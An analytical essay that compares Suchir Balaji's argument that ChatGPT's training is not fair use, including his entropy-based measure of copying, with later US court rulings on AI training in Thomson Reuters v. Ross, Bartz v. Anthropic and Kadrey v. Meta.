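# Suchir Balaji's fair-use analysis of ChatGPT, compared with later court rulings and reports

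## What Balaji argued about ChatGPT

Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Critics rely on it when they quote novels. Companies that build generative models (programs that compose new text or images) also rely on it, because training them involves copying a vast amount of other people's work. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, says it trains on public data "in a manner protected by fair use and related principles", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024).

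Suchir Balaji was a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped organise the training data for GPT-4 (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26*). He left in August 2024. On 23 October he published *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024), arguing that none of the four fair-use factors seems to favour ChatGPT's use of its training data. He died the following month, before any of the court rulings that bear on his argument.

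The essay disclosed no inside information, as Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025) noted in *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*. It applies legal and mathematical reasoning to public facts, so readers can check it.

### Four factors and three cases

Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 lists what judges must weigh:

- Factor one: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
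- Factor two: the nature of the copied work. Creative writing gets more protection than factual writing.
- Factor three: how much of the work the copier took, in relation to the whole.
- Factor four: the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

No single factor settles a fair-use case, and judges apply the factors to one particular use at a time. Balaji acknowledged this at the outset and analyzed only ChatGPT, not generative AI in general, though he thought similar arguments would apply to many other products. He based his account of the law on three cases.

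The oldest concerns George Washington's letters. Charles Upham had written a two-volume life of Washington that told the story largely in Washington's own words, and 353 of its 866 pages matched pages in Jared Sparks's twelve-volume edition of the writings. The federal Circuit Court, D. Massachusetts, in *Folsom et al. v. Marsh et al* (1841), ruled against Upham and the booksellers. A reviewer may quote at length in order to criticise, Justice Story wrote, but someone who quotes the best parts so as to "supersede the use of the original work" commits piracy. Story also looked at the purpose of the selection, the quantity and value of the material, and the damage to sales, which is most of the modern list already. (Balaji described the case as one about copying from a biography. Upham copied the letters, and nobody complained that he had taken anything from Sparks's own life of Washington.)

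In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court held that it was fair use for Google to scan books without permission and let people search the text and see short snippets. The court found the purpose "highly transformative", and a use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. A search index tells people which books contain a phrase, which is not why people buy novels. The court also found that the snippets did not give the public "a significant market substitute for the protected aspects of the originals".

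The third case limited that idea. Andy Warhol had made a silkscreen of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 his foundation licensed the silkscreen to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. In *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith et al* (2023), the Supreme Court of the United States held that factor one favoured Goldsmith despite Warhol's new style, because both pictures served as portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him and the licence was commercial. The justices called substitution (people using the new product in place of the original) "copyright's bête noire" and treated difference of purpose as a matter of degree. They also noted in passing that copyright does not cover facts and ideas. Balaji quoted the passages on substitution at length but did not address the rule on facts and ideas, and several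 weaknesses of his analysis result from that omission.

### Market harm and substitution

Balaji began with factor four because he thought that it and factor one matter most in practice. He could not measure the harm to ChatGPT's sources directly because, he wrote, the contents of the training data are not public and the effects will differ from source to source. He therefore used evidence about websites that ChatGPT might plausibly have hurt.

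His main example was Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that the site lost about 1 million visitors a day, or roughly 12% of its traffic, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They predicted the visits it would otherwise have had by using a weighted mix of popular websites whose traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's before the release. The number of new questions also fell. The people still asking had older accounts on average, which suggests that newcomers were leaving or never arriving. Balaji acknowledged that Reddit showed no similar fall, although that comparison covered only posts in Reddit's developer forums, not visits to the site.

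The decline itself looks well supported. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, also compared Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT should not have affected, and found that activity on Stack Overflow dropped when ChatGPT appeared. Burtch and colleagues caution that some other event at the same time could explain part of the drop they estimated, and that their data end in March 2023.

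It is less clear what the decline proves under factor four, which concerns the effect of the *copying* on the market for the copied work. A chatbot that had learned programming from manuals alone might have drawn the same visitors away. Burtch and colleagues found larger falls in topics with more public code and discussion for a model to learn from, which is some evidence against this, though they describe the correlation as rough. Balaji also cited Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares dropped 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. But he added that he was not claiming OpenAI had trained on either Stack Overflow or Chegg. That caveat weakens his argument considerably, because if OpenAI never copied Chegg's material, Chegg's loss is ordinary competition, which factor four does not cover.

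Balaji's other argument under factor four concerned lost licence fees. OpenAI and Google had signed deals to license training data from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press, News Corp and others. He reasoned that a market for training licences therefore exists, and that a developer who trains without a licence deprives the copyright owner of revenue. This loss would count as market harm even if no reader ever switched to ChatGPT.

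This reasoning is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law requires the developer to pay one, and that depends on whether training is fair use. The deals also don't show that the companies thought they needed permission. A developer might pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get material it cannot download. O'Brien reports, for example, that OpenAI's agreement with the Associated Press gives the company access to part of the agency's text archives. Balaji partly conceded the point when he remarked that it was unclear why anyone would sign such agreements if training were fair use, but he then set the question aside.

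Harm to the market does not always defeat fair use. A harsh review can hurt a book's sales, but the reviewer may still quote from the book because the review doesn't substitute for it. So under factor one, Balaji had to show that ChatGPT's harm comes from substitution. He thought it was hopeless to ask about "the purpose" of a product as broad as ChatGPT, let alone of the whole internet, and asked instead whether ChatGPT harms the market by producing substitutes or indirectly, as a review does.

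Balaji thought the answer was obvious, and gave the example of a programmer who wants to know why 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004 in floating-point, the format computers usually use for decimals. Stack Overflow has an answer, and ChatGPT will write one. Balaji argued that the two answers are not "substantially similar", the usual legal test for an infringing copy, but that they serve the same basic purpose, so a programmer who has read one does not need the other. He added that substitution comes in degrees, since an existing answer about 0.2 + 0.4, or a general explanation of how floating-point numbers work, would also do for a reader willing to think a little harder.

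Balaji's argument is persuasive as a description of what happened to Stack Overflow, but the wording of the rulings he cites weakens it as a legal argument. The Google Books court referred to a substitute for the *protected aspects* of a book, and the Supreme Court quoted similar language from that ruling in the Warhol case. Copyright does not protect the reason why 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't equal exactly 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. If ChatGPT explains it in fresh words, its answer fully replaces the web page for the programmer but may not reproduce anything that copyright protects.

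Balaji would presumably reply that OpenAI still had to copy whole pages to build a machine that can do this. The main question is then whether judges should count the effect of the outputs against the training copies even when the outputs contain none of the protected expression. Balaji assumed they should. Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, argues nearly the opposite, that training is generally a "non-expressive use", and so probably fair, as long as the model does not pass the original expression on to new audiences.

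The floating-point question Balaji chose also favours his argument. In *Suchir Balaji asks*, a broadly sympathetic response, Bernoff had ChatGPT describe Donald Trump's position on tariffs in a sonnet. He observed that this does transform the news sources behind it, since none of them is written that way, and he found the matter less clear-cut than Balaji did. Under the Supreme Court's approach, the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a single example of substitution cannot settle the first fair-use factor for a product with so many uses.

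Balaji discussed factor two only briefly and thought it the least important of the four. He doubted that it would strongly support fair use, because material on the internet ranges from fiction to bare fact but copyright covers most of it to some degree. His doubt seems reasonable for the internet as a whole, but factor two probably favors OpenAI for Stack Overflow, his own leading example, because answers about programming are highly factual and practical.

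### The amount taken, in bits

Balaji tried something new on factor three. If the factor is judged by the model's input, OpenAI took entire works, which weighs against fair use. But ChatGPT's replies are almost never copies of its training text, so OpenAI took almost nothing if the factor is judged by the output. Balaji thought that looking for copies in the output understates how much OpenAI took. On his account, copyright protects creative choices, because if it protected only an author's exact words, anyone could escape it with small changes. A collage artist, for example, owns the arrangement but not the pictures in it, and a novelist chooses how to combine existing words. These choices can be counted using information theory.

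Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The entropy of a text is its average uncertainty, in bits per character. Predictable text has low entropy. For example, a reader of English expects "u" after "q" and learns little from seeing it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the entropy of typical English at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

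Write X for the training data and Y for the model's outputs. The information they share, their mutual information, is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outputs for someone who does not know which data the model learned from, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know. This is a textbook identity, and *Relationship Between Entropy and Mutual Information*, a page of notes on information theory, gives the short proof. Factor three concerns the amount taken in relation to the original, so Balaji divided by the information in the original and called the result relative mutual information:

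RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

Suppose the original is a record of ten coin tosses, which holds 10 bits. A copyist keeps five of the results and tosses again for the other five. The copy has 10 bits of uncertainty for someone who has never seen the original and 5 bits for someone who has. The original and the copy therefore share 5 bits, so the relative mutual information is 5/10, or 50%.

For a real model one of these quantities is out of reach. H(Y|X) is easy to estimate from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. H(Y) is not, because it covers the outputs the model would have produced from every dataset it might have had. Balaji got round this with an assumption, that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). A model that fits its data perfectly will match the entropy of the data, he argued, as will one that memorises it, while a model that fits badly may add noise and go higher. If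 the assumption holds, putting H(X) in place of H(Y) can only lower the result, which gives a minimum:

RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

In plain terms, the more predictable the outputs, the larger the share that must have come from the training data.

To illustrate, Balaji further trained GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, on some of Shakespeare's works and then prompted it with "First Citizen:". After one pass through the text, the model produced something novel, high in entropy and incoherent. After five passes, it mixed memorised passages with new ones. After ten, it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*. This is regurgitation, the output of training text word for word or nearly so. The demonstration is small, but only the number of passes changes, so the fall in entropy has one plausible cause, and anyone can compare the output with the play.

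Then he turned to ChatGPT. Its replies are predictable mainly, he said, because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage after the initial training in which the model learns to give the kind of reply that human raters prefer. Raters dislike invented facts, randomness tends to produce them, and so the process squeezes randomness out. For a handful of sample queries he estimated that 73% to 94% of the output corresponds to information in the training data. If English has 0.95 bits per character, the midpoint of Shannon's range, those figures correspond to output entropies of about 0.26 and 0.06 bits per character:

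1 − 0.26/0.95 ≈ 0.73

1 − 0.06/0.95 ≈ 0.94

The choice of 0.95 affects both scores, especially the lower one. With Shannon's 0.6, the same two outputs would score 57% and 90%, and with his 1.3, they would score 80% and 95%.

### What the measure counts

The bigger problem is the assumption about H(Y). In the coin example, if the copyist never looks at the original and writes "heads" ten times, H(Y) and H(Y|X) are both zero. The mutual information is also zero, meaning the copy contains no information from the original. Yet the formula for the minimum gives 1 − 0/10, or 100%. It fails because H(Y) is far below H(X), and the formula gives a high result for a low-entropy output whether the copyist memorised the original or ignored it.

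If a user asks ChatGPT a question with one right answer, such as the capital of France, it will write "Paris" with near certainty. The reply has almost no entropy, so under Balaji's formula nearly all of it comes from the training data, even though the reply would be the same whether the model had learned it from an encyclopaedia, a travel blog or an atlas that OpenAI had paid for. Balaji compared the entropy of replies to particular queries with that of English in general, but the query alone removes much of the uncertainty about the reply.

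Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, which Balaji did recognise. He warned that his figures could be too high if this stage pushes H(Y) below H(X). It very likely does, since raters' preferences narrow the range of replies whatever text the model started from. He still maintained that low entropy and borrowed information clearly go together in practice, and pointed to ChatGPT's jokes, which are almost the same every time and which he took to be memorised. They may be, but a model that raters had steered towards a few safe jokes would repeat them just as often, and only finding the jokes in older text would show which explanation is right.

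Even a perfect estimate would measure the wrong thing for a copyright case. A reply that opens with a stock phrase, uses simple grammar and states a familiar fact is highly predictable, so the formula counts most of it as taken, even though copyright protects none of those elements. Balaji treated "creative choices" and "information" as the same thing, but only part of the information in a text is its author's creative expression. Scholars dispute how much of that expression a model learns. Defenders of the AI companies hold that a model learns only uncopyrightable information about the works, a claim that Charlesworth (2025) attacks in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*. Relative mutual information cannot settle the dispute because it counts protected and unprotected information together.

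Factor three also concerns one copyrighted work, the one whose owner is suing, while X in Balaji's formula is the whole training dataset. At his rate, a dataset of a billion characters holds about 950 million bits. A thousand-character reply as varied as ordinary English holds about 950 bits, so it cannot contain more than a millionth of what is in the dataset. Balaji's estimates came out at 73% to 94% only because he compared information per character rather than in total. As he worded them, they describe how much of a *reply* comes from the training data, which is a sensible thing to measure. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides by the information in the output to estimate how much of an AI-assisted text comes from its human user. Factor three instead concerns how much of the source was taken. A reply could draw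 94% of its content from the training data and still take a negligible fraction of any one author's book. Later measurements of memorised text avoid this difficulty by looking for particular passages from particular books.

Balaji claimed less for the calculation than the percentages might suggest. He called it "pretty rough" and described exact measurement as an open research question. He concluded only that the amount taken is not trivial, so that even the interpretation of factor three most favorable to OpenAI would not clearly support fair use. That conclusion hardly depends on the calculation, because OpenAI copied whole works to train the model, and occasional regurgitation would be enough to show that some of their expression appears in its output.

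Lawyers who commented on the essay criticized it. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property attorney, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that it read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer" without a thorough understanding of the subject. Another, who asked not to be named, told them it "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". Their published remarks do not specify the errors. The most likely candidate is that Balaji treated everything ChatGPT gets from a text as if the author owned it, which affects both the floating-point example and the entropy figures.

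## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: training a tool to replace the original

The earliest of the rulings that bear on Balaji's argument concerns a search engine for lawyers. Westlaw, a legal-research service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes court opinions with headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of individual points of law in the opinion. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters holds a copyright in the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to let lawyers search by asking questions in plain language. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

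Ross then bought training data from a company called LegalEase, whose writers produced about 25,000 memos. Montgomery-Reeves explained in the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), that each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they labelled great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. The program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

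The finished tool was not generative. It answered queries with passages from a bank of about ten million public court opinions, so its users never saw a headnote. The case is therefore a good test of an assumption behind Balaji's floating-point example, that a product can count as a harmful substitute even when it shows people nothing the author owns. Ross meant to build a substitute for Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did.

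### How the court reached 2,243 headnotes

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes. In the trial court's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) found infringement for about a tenth of them on summary judgment, a ruling without trial, allowed only if the evidence leaves no factual dispute that matters.

The request covered two batches. Bibas left the larger one, of 5,367 headnotes, for trial because Thomson Reuters had not established that the memo questions copied them. The other batch held 2,830, and here Ross's own expert had reported that the questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared question, headnote and opinion one by one. He ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243 headnotes for which he thought no reasonable jury could deny the copying. The figure therefore counts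 only the clearest cases and is not an estimate of how much Ross copied. (Even for these, a jury might still find that some of the copyrights had expired.)

The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas made up an example. In it, an opinion explains that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has at least a minimal degree of creativity. The headnote restates this slightly more briefly, and the memo question is the headnote with "Does" and "mean" added.

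The other issue in the case was whether a sentence like that can be copyrighted. In 2023 Bibas had thought a jury should decide this, but he changed his mind after comparing the editor to a sculptor, who creates something original by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On that reasoning, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is protected. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the appeals court agreed that the 2,243 headnotes were original but did not decide whether a verbatim headnote would be, because none of them was a verbatim copy.

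### Fair use in the trial court

Bibas had also left fair use to a jury in 2023. In February 2025 he decided it himself, ruling for Thomson Reuters. He found that factors one and four favoured Thomson Reuters and factors two and three favoured Ross.

On factor one, Ross argued that the headnotes never reached its customers and that it had only turned them into numerical data about how legal words relate to each other. It relied on software cases in which judges had allowed copying at an intermediate step. In one, a company copied source code to make games that would run on another firm's system. Bibas distinguished these cases because they concerned functional code and the copying was necessary to get at ideas that nobody owned, whereas Ross had no such need to copy the headnotes. He therefore looked at the broad purpose of the use, as the Supreme Court had done in Warhol. He concluded that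 Ross took the headnotes to make it easier to develop a competing research tool, and that this use was commercial and not transformative.

Factor two went to Ross because writing headnotes takes less creativity than writing a novel. Ross also won factor three because it made no headnotes available to the public. On that factor, Bibas relied on the Google Books ruling, in which the judges had considered how much of a work the copier makes available to the public as a competing substitute.

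For factor four, Bibas considered the market for legal research, where Ross "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute", and a potential market for data to train legal AI. He wrote that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used its headnotes for such training, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Ross had the burden of proof and had not shown that these markets did not exist or would not suffer.

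This is close to Balaji's argument about lost licence fees, and it is circular in the same way. It also fits the facts poorly, because Thomson Reuters had refused Ross's request for a licence, so Ross's copying supposedly prevented a sale that Thomson Reuters did not want to make. The substitution finding is much firmer. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought Bibas was obviously wrong to rank factor four above the others, given what the Supreme Court has said since the 1990s, but accepted that his finding of market harm might be reasonable because Ross openly set out to compete with Westlaw.

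### The appeal

The case went to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Ross's lawyer opened the June 2026 hearing with a decision the court had made that April, according to the transcript (Third Circuit, 2026). The court had found that the company UpCodes was probably making fair use of technical standards that had become part of building law. UpCodes had copied the standards whole, and the judges accepted this because people must read all of a standard to comply with it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The comparison did not help Ross much. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute for Westlaw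 and whether its use was transformative.

On 29 September 2026 the court affirmed Bibas's decision, in the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Her reasoning on factor one resembles his. She wrote that using the headnotes to train a program "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (quoted in Jacobs, 2026, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*). But Ross used them to build a product that helps researchers find the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

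Brinsa describes how the court distinguished the earlier cases. Google's book search served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to stop using Westlaw. In the software cases the copying was necessary, but Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions. It used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court held that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

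The two courts disagreed on factor three. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is about 22,000, so the figure must refer to all the headnotes in dispute. The 2,243 are about 0.008%.) Bibas had already rejected this argument from percentages, but he gave Ross the factor because its customers never saw a headnote. The appeals court gave the factor to Thomson Reuters. It reasoned that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed, given that the opinions were free and Ross's purpose was not transformative.

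Balaji had described the same choice between judging the input and judging the output, and he meant his entropy calculation to show that even judging the output would not clearly help OpenAI. The Third Circuit's approach makes the calculation unnecessary because it starts from what the developer copied. But developers do not automatically lose on factor three under this approach. Copying a whole work can be reasonable if the purpose requires it, as the UpCodes decision showed, so the result depends largely on how a court has already answered factor one.

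Accounts of factor four differ. Brinsa writes that Thomson Reuters won it because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. *Third Circuit Rules AI Training Fair Use Defeated by Emerging Licensing Markets* (Mills, 2026) presents the loss of a licensing market as the basis of the whole decision. According to Mills, the court called the market for licensing headnotes as AI training material "rapidly developing" and did not think the absence of licences to other companies disproved that market.

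The court most likely relied on both kinds of harm, both of which Thomson Reuters had argued. At the hearing, Thomson Reuters cited Ross's payment to LegalEase as evidence of a market for training data, and Ross replied that nobody else had used headnotes for AI, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The sentence Mills quotes would be odd in an opinion that counted only substitution. But Mills goes too far in reading the decision as a rule that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves states the holding at the start of her opinion, basing it on Ross's highly similar purpose and its aim of competing directly, and does not mention licences there. Since Ross was a substitute, the court did not have to decide whether lost fees alone would have been enough.

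### From a search engine to a chatbot

Both courts looked beyond the training step to the product's purpose and gave great weight to whether it could substitute for the original, much as Balaji did in his analysis of ChatGPT.

They also supported him against an objection to which his essay was vulnerable, that an answer in new words may contain nothing that copyright protects. Ross's answers contained only public court opinions, which Thomson Reuters did not own, but the courts still treated competition from Ross's product as a reason against finding that the copying used to train it was fair use. Sag's earlier theory of training as a "non-expressive use" would have favored Ross.

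The comparison has limits, though. Bibas warned that he was considering only non-generative AI, and the appeals court took similar care, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot writes new text, so its maker has a better claim to transformative use than Ross had. In June 2025 two judges in California accepted that claim for chatbots trained on books.

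Ross also had a single function, the same one as Westlaw, which made it easy to say that they shared an ultimate purpose. ChatGPT has no single purpose, as Balaji acknowledged, so a court could apply the reasoning in Ross to some of its uses but not others.

The evidence of harm in Ross was also simpler than Balaji's. The single plaintiff had lost customers to the defendant. Balaji cited a fall in traffic at Stack Overflow, and he did not claim that OpenAI had trained on the site.

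Whether a court would find a chatbot developer's copying necessary is harder to predict. Ross lost partly because free judicial opinions would have served it just as well. A chatbot developer can argue that no free collection could replace the books and articles it copies, and that it copies them to learn facts and patterns of language that nobody owns. That argument seems closer to the software cases. But the developer could also pay for licences. OpenAI has signed them with several publishers, so anyone suing it over lost fees can show real contracts, while Thomson Reuters had to rely largely on a market that was still developing.

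Reactions to the appeal ruling were divided. The full title of Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) adds that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Under the merger rule, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the words, because that would amount to protecting the idea. Bibas had rejected this defence because, he said, a point of law can be expressed in many ways. That is hard to believe from his invented example, whose three versions are nearly the same sentence. Westlaw also tells its editors to keep headnotes short and generally follow the court's language, which leaves them few choices. However, the 2,243 headnotes were the ones whose wording clearly differed from the opinion, so there was at least one other way to make each point. The criticism seems stronger against Bibas's view that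 every headnote is protected than against the narrower result on appeal.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, took the opposite view. Madigan (2026) wrote for the group, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, that the court's reasoning also threatens companies that make chatbots. Lawyers had made a milder claim about the trial ruling. Levi, Feirman and colleagues (2025), in *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, thought some of Bibas's reasoning might prove persuasive in cases about generative models.

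Madigan has a point about the method, because the court's treatment of training as an intermediate step doesn't depend on whether the finished product retrieves text or writes it. A chatbot company can therefore no longer expect to win in the Third Circuit merely by showing that it used the works for training. It would have to show that its product does something different from the works it copied. That would be difficult for a chatbot sold to lawyers as a replacement for Westlaw, and much easier for one that writes poetry.

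## Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta: training chatbots on books

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal trial court in California ruled two days apart on whether training chatbots on books was fair use. Both found the training fair on the evidence they had, because a chatbot does something very different from a book. They disagreed about factor four, which Balaji had put first, and one thought most developers would lose future cases.

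### Three uses of the same books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In 2024, it began buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings, scanning the pages and throwing the paper away. It put the pirated and scanned copies in a central library that it meant to keep forever, and its engineers picked out the books they thought best for training.

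Anthropic argued that all this was one use, training. Alsup counted three and ruled on each:

- Training Claude's models on the books was fair use.
- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for, and there was no evidence that any file left the company.
- Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic held on to pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them, so training could not excuse the whole collection.

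Google had also copied whole books without permission. But according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Alsup thought Google's case was different because Google started from authorised copies in libraries and put its scans directly to a fair use.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) quotes a passage in which he went further, writing that pirating a book that one could buy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses it for a transformative purpose and then discards it. He added that he did not need this rule to decide the case, so a developer who downloads pirated books only to train on them could still argue fair use.

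### Why Alsup thought training was fair

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" because the models had learned how fragments of text relate to each other so that they could answer new prompts with new writing. The authors compared this to training a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but said that although people may have to pay to get hold of a book, charging them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable". He did not follow the trial ruling in Ross because Ross's tool only found existing court opinions.

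The authors did not allege that Claude had ever shown anyone an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the user, and Alsup compared this to Google's limits on snippets. He assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word, but this did not change the result because none of that text reached the public. If users had seen infringing text, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

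On factor four, the authors argued that Claude would help people write books that compete with theirs. Alsup did not deny this, but wrote that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works, and that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of competition. This follows from his view of the outputs, because a thriller that contains none of Bartz's expression competes with her novels as any other thriller does.

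The comparison has a weakness, though. A teacher who assigns a novel doesn't usually copy it, so the question of fair use doesn't arise. Anthropic copied each book so many times that it told the court it could not practically estimate the number.

Alsup also refused to count lost licence fees. He accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but wrote that it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit" (quoted by the law firm Kilpatrick). There was some evidence of such a market. Anthropic sent an email or two to major publishers about licences in 2024, then let the conversations lapse, and another large technology company soon signed a deal with a major publisher. Under Alsup's reasoning, neither this evidence nor the deals that Balaji listed would make a difference.

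### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated library for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case and that Martínez-Olguín rejected arguments that it was too small.

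The payment does not show that training was unlawful, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training and the money settles a dispute about how the company got its books. A settlement also does not decide any question of law. Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid a trial, since the Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which for 482,000 books comes to more than $70 billion. That risk also makes $3,000 per book a poor guide to what a training licence is worth.

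### Market dilution

The thirteen plaintiffs in Kadrey v. Meta, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, accused Meta of copying their books to train its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but it gave up on licensing and downloaded the books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free copies regardless of copyright.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Most of his discussion of factor four, however, concerns an argument that could have beaten Meta. He called it market dilution, meaning harm from a flood of competing works that need not resemble any single original. It runs as follows:

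1. People can use a model trained on books to write new ones in a tiny fraction of the usual time and with little creativity of their own, so they can produce enormous numbers of them.
2. The new books need not copy anything. A machine-written romance competes with human-written romances because it belongs to the same genre.
3. Some readers buy the machine-written book instead, or never notice the human-written one among so many.
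4. Authors then earn less and have less reason to write, which is the harm that copyright is meant to prevent.

The size of the harm depends on the baseline. Chhabria's was a world in which developers still build models but do not train them on copyrighted books. He expected those models to write worse books, so at least part of the competition would come from the copying.

Meta replied that a model's outputs should count only if they infringe, which is also Sag's position. "But that can't be right," Chhabria wrote, because a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other. Earlier courts had little reason to consider this, since one loosely similar book does hardly any damage to another, but a model can generate millions. Chhabria considered market harm more important than purpose, so he thought dilution could defeat fair use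 even when the purpose is highly transformative. The Copyright Office had supported a similar theory the month before.

He did not expect every author to suffer equally:

| Probably more exposed | Probably less exposed |
|---|---|
| News and magazine articles | Memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them |
| Gardening guides and similar nonfiction | Classic novels such as *The Catcher in the Rye* |
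| Typical romance and spy novels | Established names such as Agatha Christie |
| Lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson | Robert Caro's famous one |

Christie's own sales would probably survive, he wrote, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed.

Chhabria also rejected Alsup's comparison of training a chatbot to teaching children to write. He called it "inapt" and said that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works. The two groups that disagreed about Ross also disagreed here. The Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, called Alsup's comparison absurd, while Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) praised Alsup's analysis as "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

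Chhabria is right that the scale is different, but it is less clear that scale turns lawful competition into a copyright harm. Nobody owns the romance genre, so a novelist has no claim against other romance writers, however many there are. Chhabria's best answer is that the model competes better because its developer copied the novelists' own expression. If so, his argument depends largely on how much worse a model would write without copyrighted books, which is a question of evidence.

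### Why Meta still won

The authors had mainly argued two other kinds of market harm, and Chhabria called both "clear losers".

One was regurgitation. Meta had trained Llama not to repeat its sources. When Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out memorised text, no model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 from the model most prone to repeating text in 60% of her tests, and conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of a book. Google's snippets could add up to 16% of a book, and the appeals court had still found fair use.

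The other was lost licence fees. Chhabria thought this argument was circular, because it would make factor four favour the copyright owner in every case. He followed earlier rulings that exclude lost fees when the licence would be for a transformative purpose, so he found it irrelevant whether a market for training licences exists. The exclusion would not have helped Ross much, because the courts in that case did not think Ross's purpose was transformative.

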